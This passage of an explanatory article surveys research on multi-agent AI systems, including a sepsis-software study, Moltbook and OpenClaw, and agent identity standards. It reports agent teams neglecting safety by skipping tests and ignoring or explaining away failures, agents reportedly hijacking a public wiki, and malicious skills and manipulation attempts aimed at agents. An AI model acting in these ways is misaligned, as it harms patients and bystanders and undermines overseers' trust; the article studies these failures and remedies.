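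Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. An extra agent that ranked the researchers' jobs by value raised the total. With clear booking instructions, the separate clinic agents reached 95.3 percent success and outperformed the single agent. For meals and bookings, software that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages worked best. Someone with authority over the shared system has to introduce such measures, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader may not exist where agents meet by chance. People with competing interests might also distrust a single agent that served all of them.

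### Teams with the same goal

Agents that share a goal can also neglect safety, so conflicting interests cannot explain every failure. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

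The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even with no false alarms, the software would have had to treat 27 people to meet the 95 percent target, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

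Teams of agents put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave elsewhere.

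Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the complete software less often. When they saw a failure outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing problems accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well. Unlike networks facing the kind of problem Olson described, these agents had nothing to gain by leaving the work to others, so a penalty would not address the cause.

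Group chat and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead who could change any part of the software, combined with a written safety specification from the manager. Either measure alone worked unevenly, and even together they left one model's teams 8 points short on the news task. All the agents were Claude models, and the comparison assumes that a single agent's balance between safety and cost is the right one.

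### From simulations to deployed agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) was meant to test designed institutions on a much larger scale. It proposes that agents write their own rules as smart contracts, that software enforce those rules, and that people settle disputes and penalize the owners of agents that misbehave. The planned experiment would compare groups of 200 agents under four arrangements, from no rules to the full system. In September 2026, Rehm noted that *AgentCity* had not reported a completed evaluation, so there is no evidence yet that the design works.

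Experiments like these can compare outcomes with and without a measure, which is rarely possible in the field. But the researchers decide how scarce a resource is and often make the goals conflict on purpose, so the failure rates don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. The results can also depend heavily on wording. In Rehm's study, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5 to 91 percent.

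Deployed agents have owners who can change their instructions, switch them off or sue one another. They also encounter attackers and, unlike agents in simulated fisheries, people who never agreed to take part. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that in 2026 a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a public German wiki, whose owner was one such bystander.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

OpenClaw, released in late 2025, lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agents can download add-on programs called skills from a public registry, ClawHub. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents wrote more than 4 million posts in the site's first eight months, but it also mentions doubts about how many participants were really agents.

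Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook developed a social order. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concludes that the site "does not yet exhibit robust socialization". Both findings could be right, because agents can copy a community's style and object to posts that break it without producing lasting leaders or reaching a consensus. Matching a style also takes almost no effort, while working together was harder. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that one study of Moltbook found that only 6.7 percent of cooperative tasks succeeded.

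Moltbook's norms gave little protection against serious abuse. A security failure exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for agents' accounts. Attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in the OpenClaw ecosystem, and investigators found more than 135,000 installations open to the internet. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that a risk assessment of 19,802 Moltbook posts found coordinated bot networks and attempts to manipulate other agents.

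People had to deal with these failures. The security company Wiz found the exposed Moltbook database and told the site's operators, who secured it within hours. OpenClaw's developers later arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills on ClawHub. An agent that criticized a bad post could not have made either change, because only the operators controlled the database and ClawHub.

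### Standards for communication and identity

Agents need common standards to work together across companies. The Model Context Protocol gives them a standard way to use tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, lets agents find and communicate with one another, and x402 lets them make small payments. Like the shared file format in the earlier example, these standards can spread without anyone being forced to adopt them.

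Holding agents responsible is harder. In Xu's design, an agent can create a new identity without anyone's approval, so one with a bad reputation could discard it and start again. Xu and AgentCity both propose making agents put down deposits that they lose for misconduct, which would make starting again more expensive. AgentCity would also link every agent to a human owner.

Ruan checked OpenClaw for 64 functions that a stable society needs, according to a sociological theory. He found evidence for at most 19 percent of them, and a similar lack of governance in other agent protocols. Ruan works for a blockchain foundation and helped design AgentCity, so he has an interest in finding such a gap, but owners' incentives are also a reason to expect one. An owner gains customers or convenience by letting an agent communicate and pay, but gains little by making it easy for strangers to trace the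 agent and complain. Traceable identities will therefore probably spread only where platforms or laws require them.
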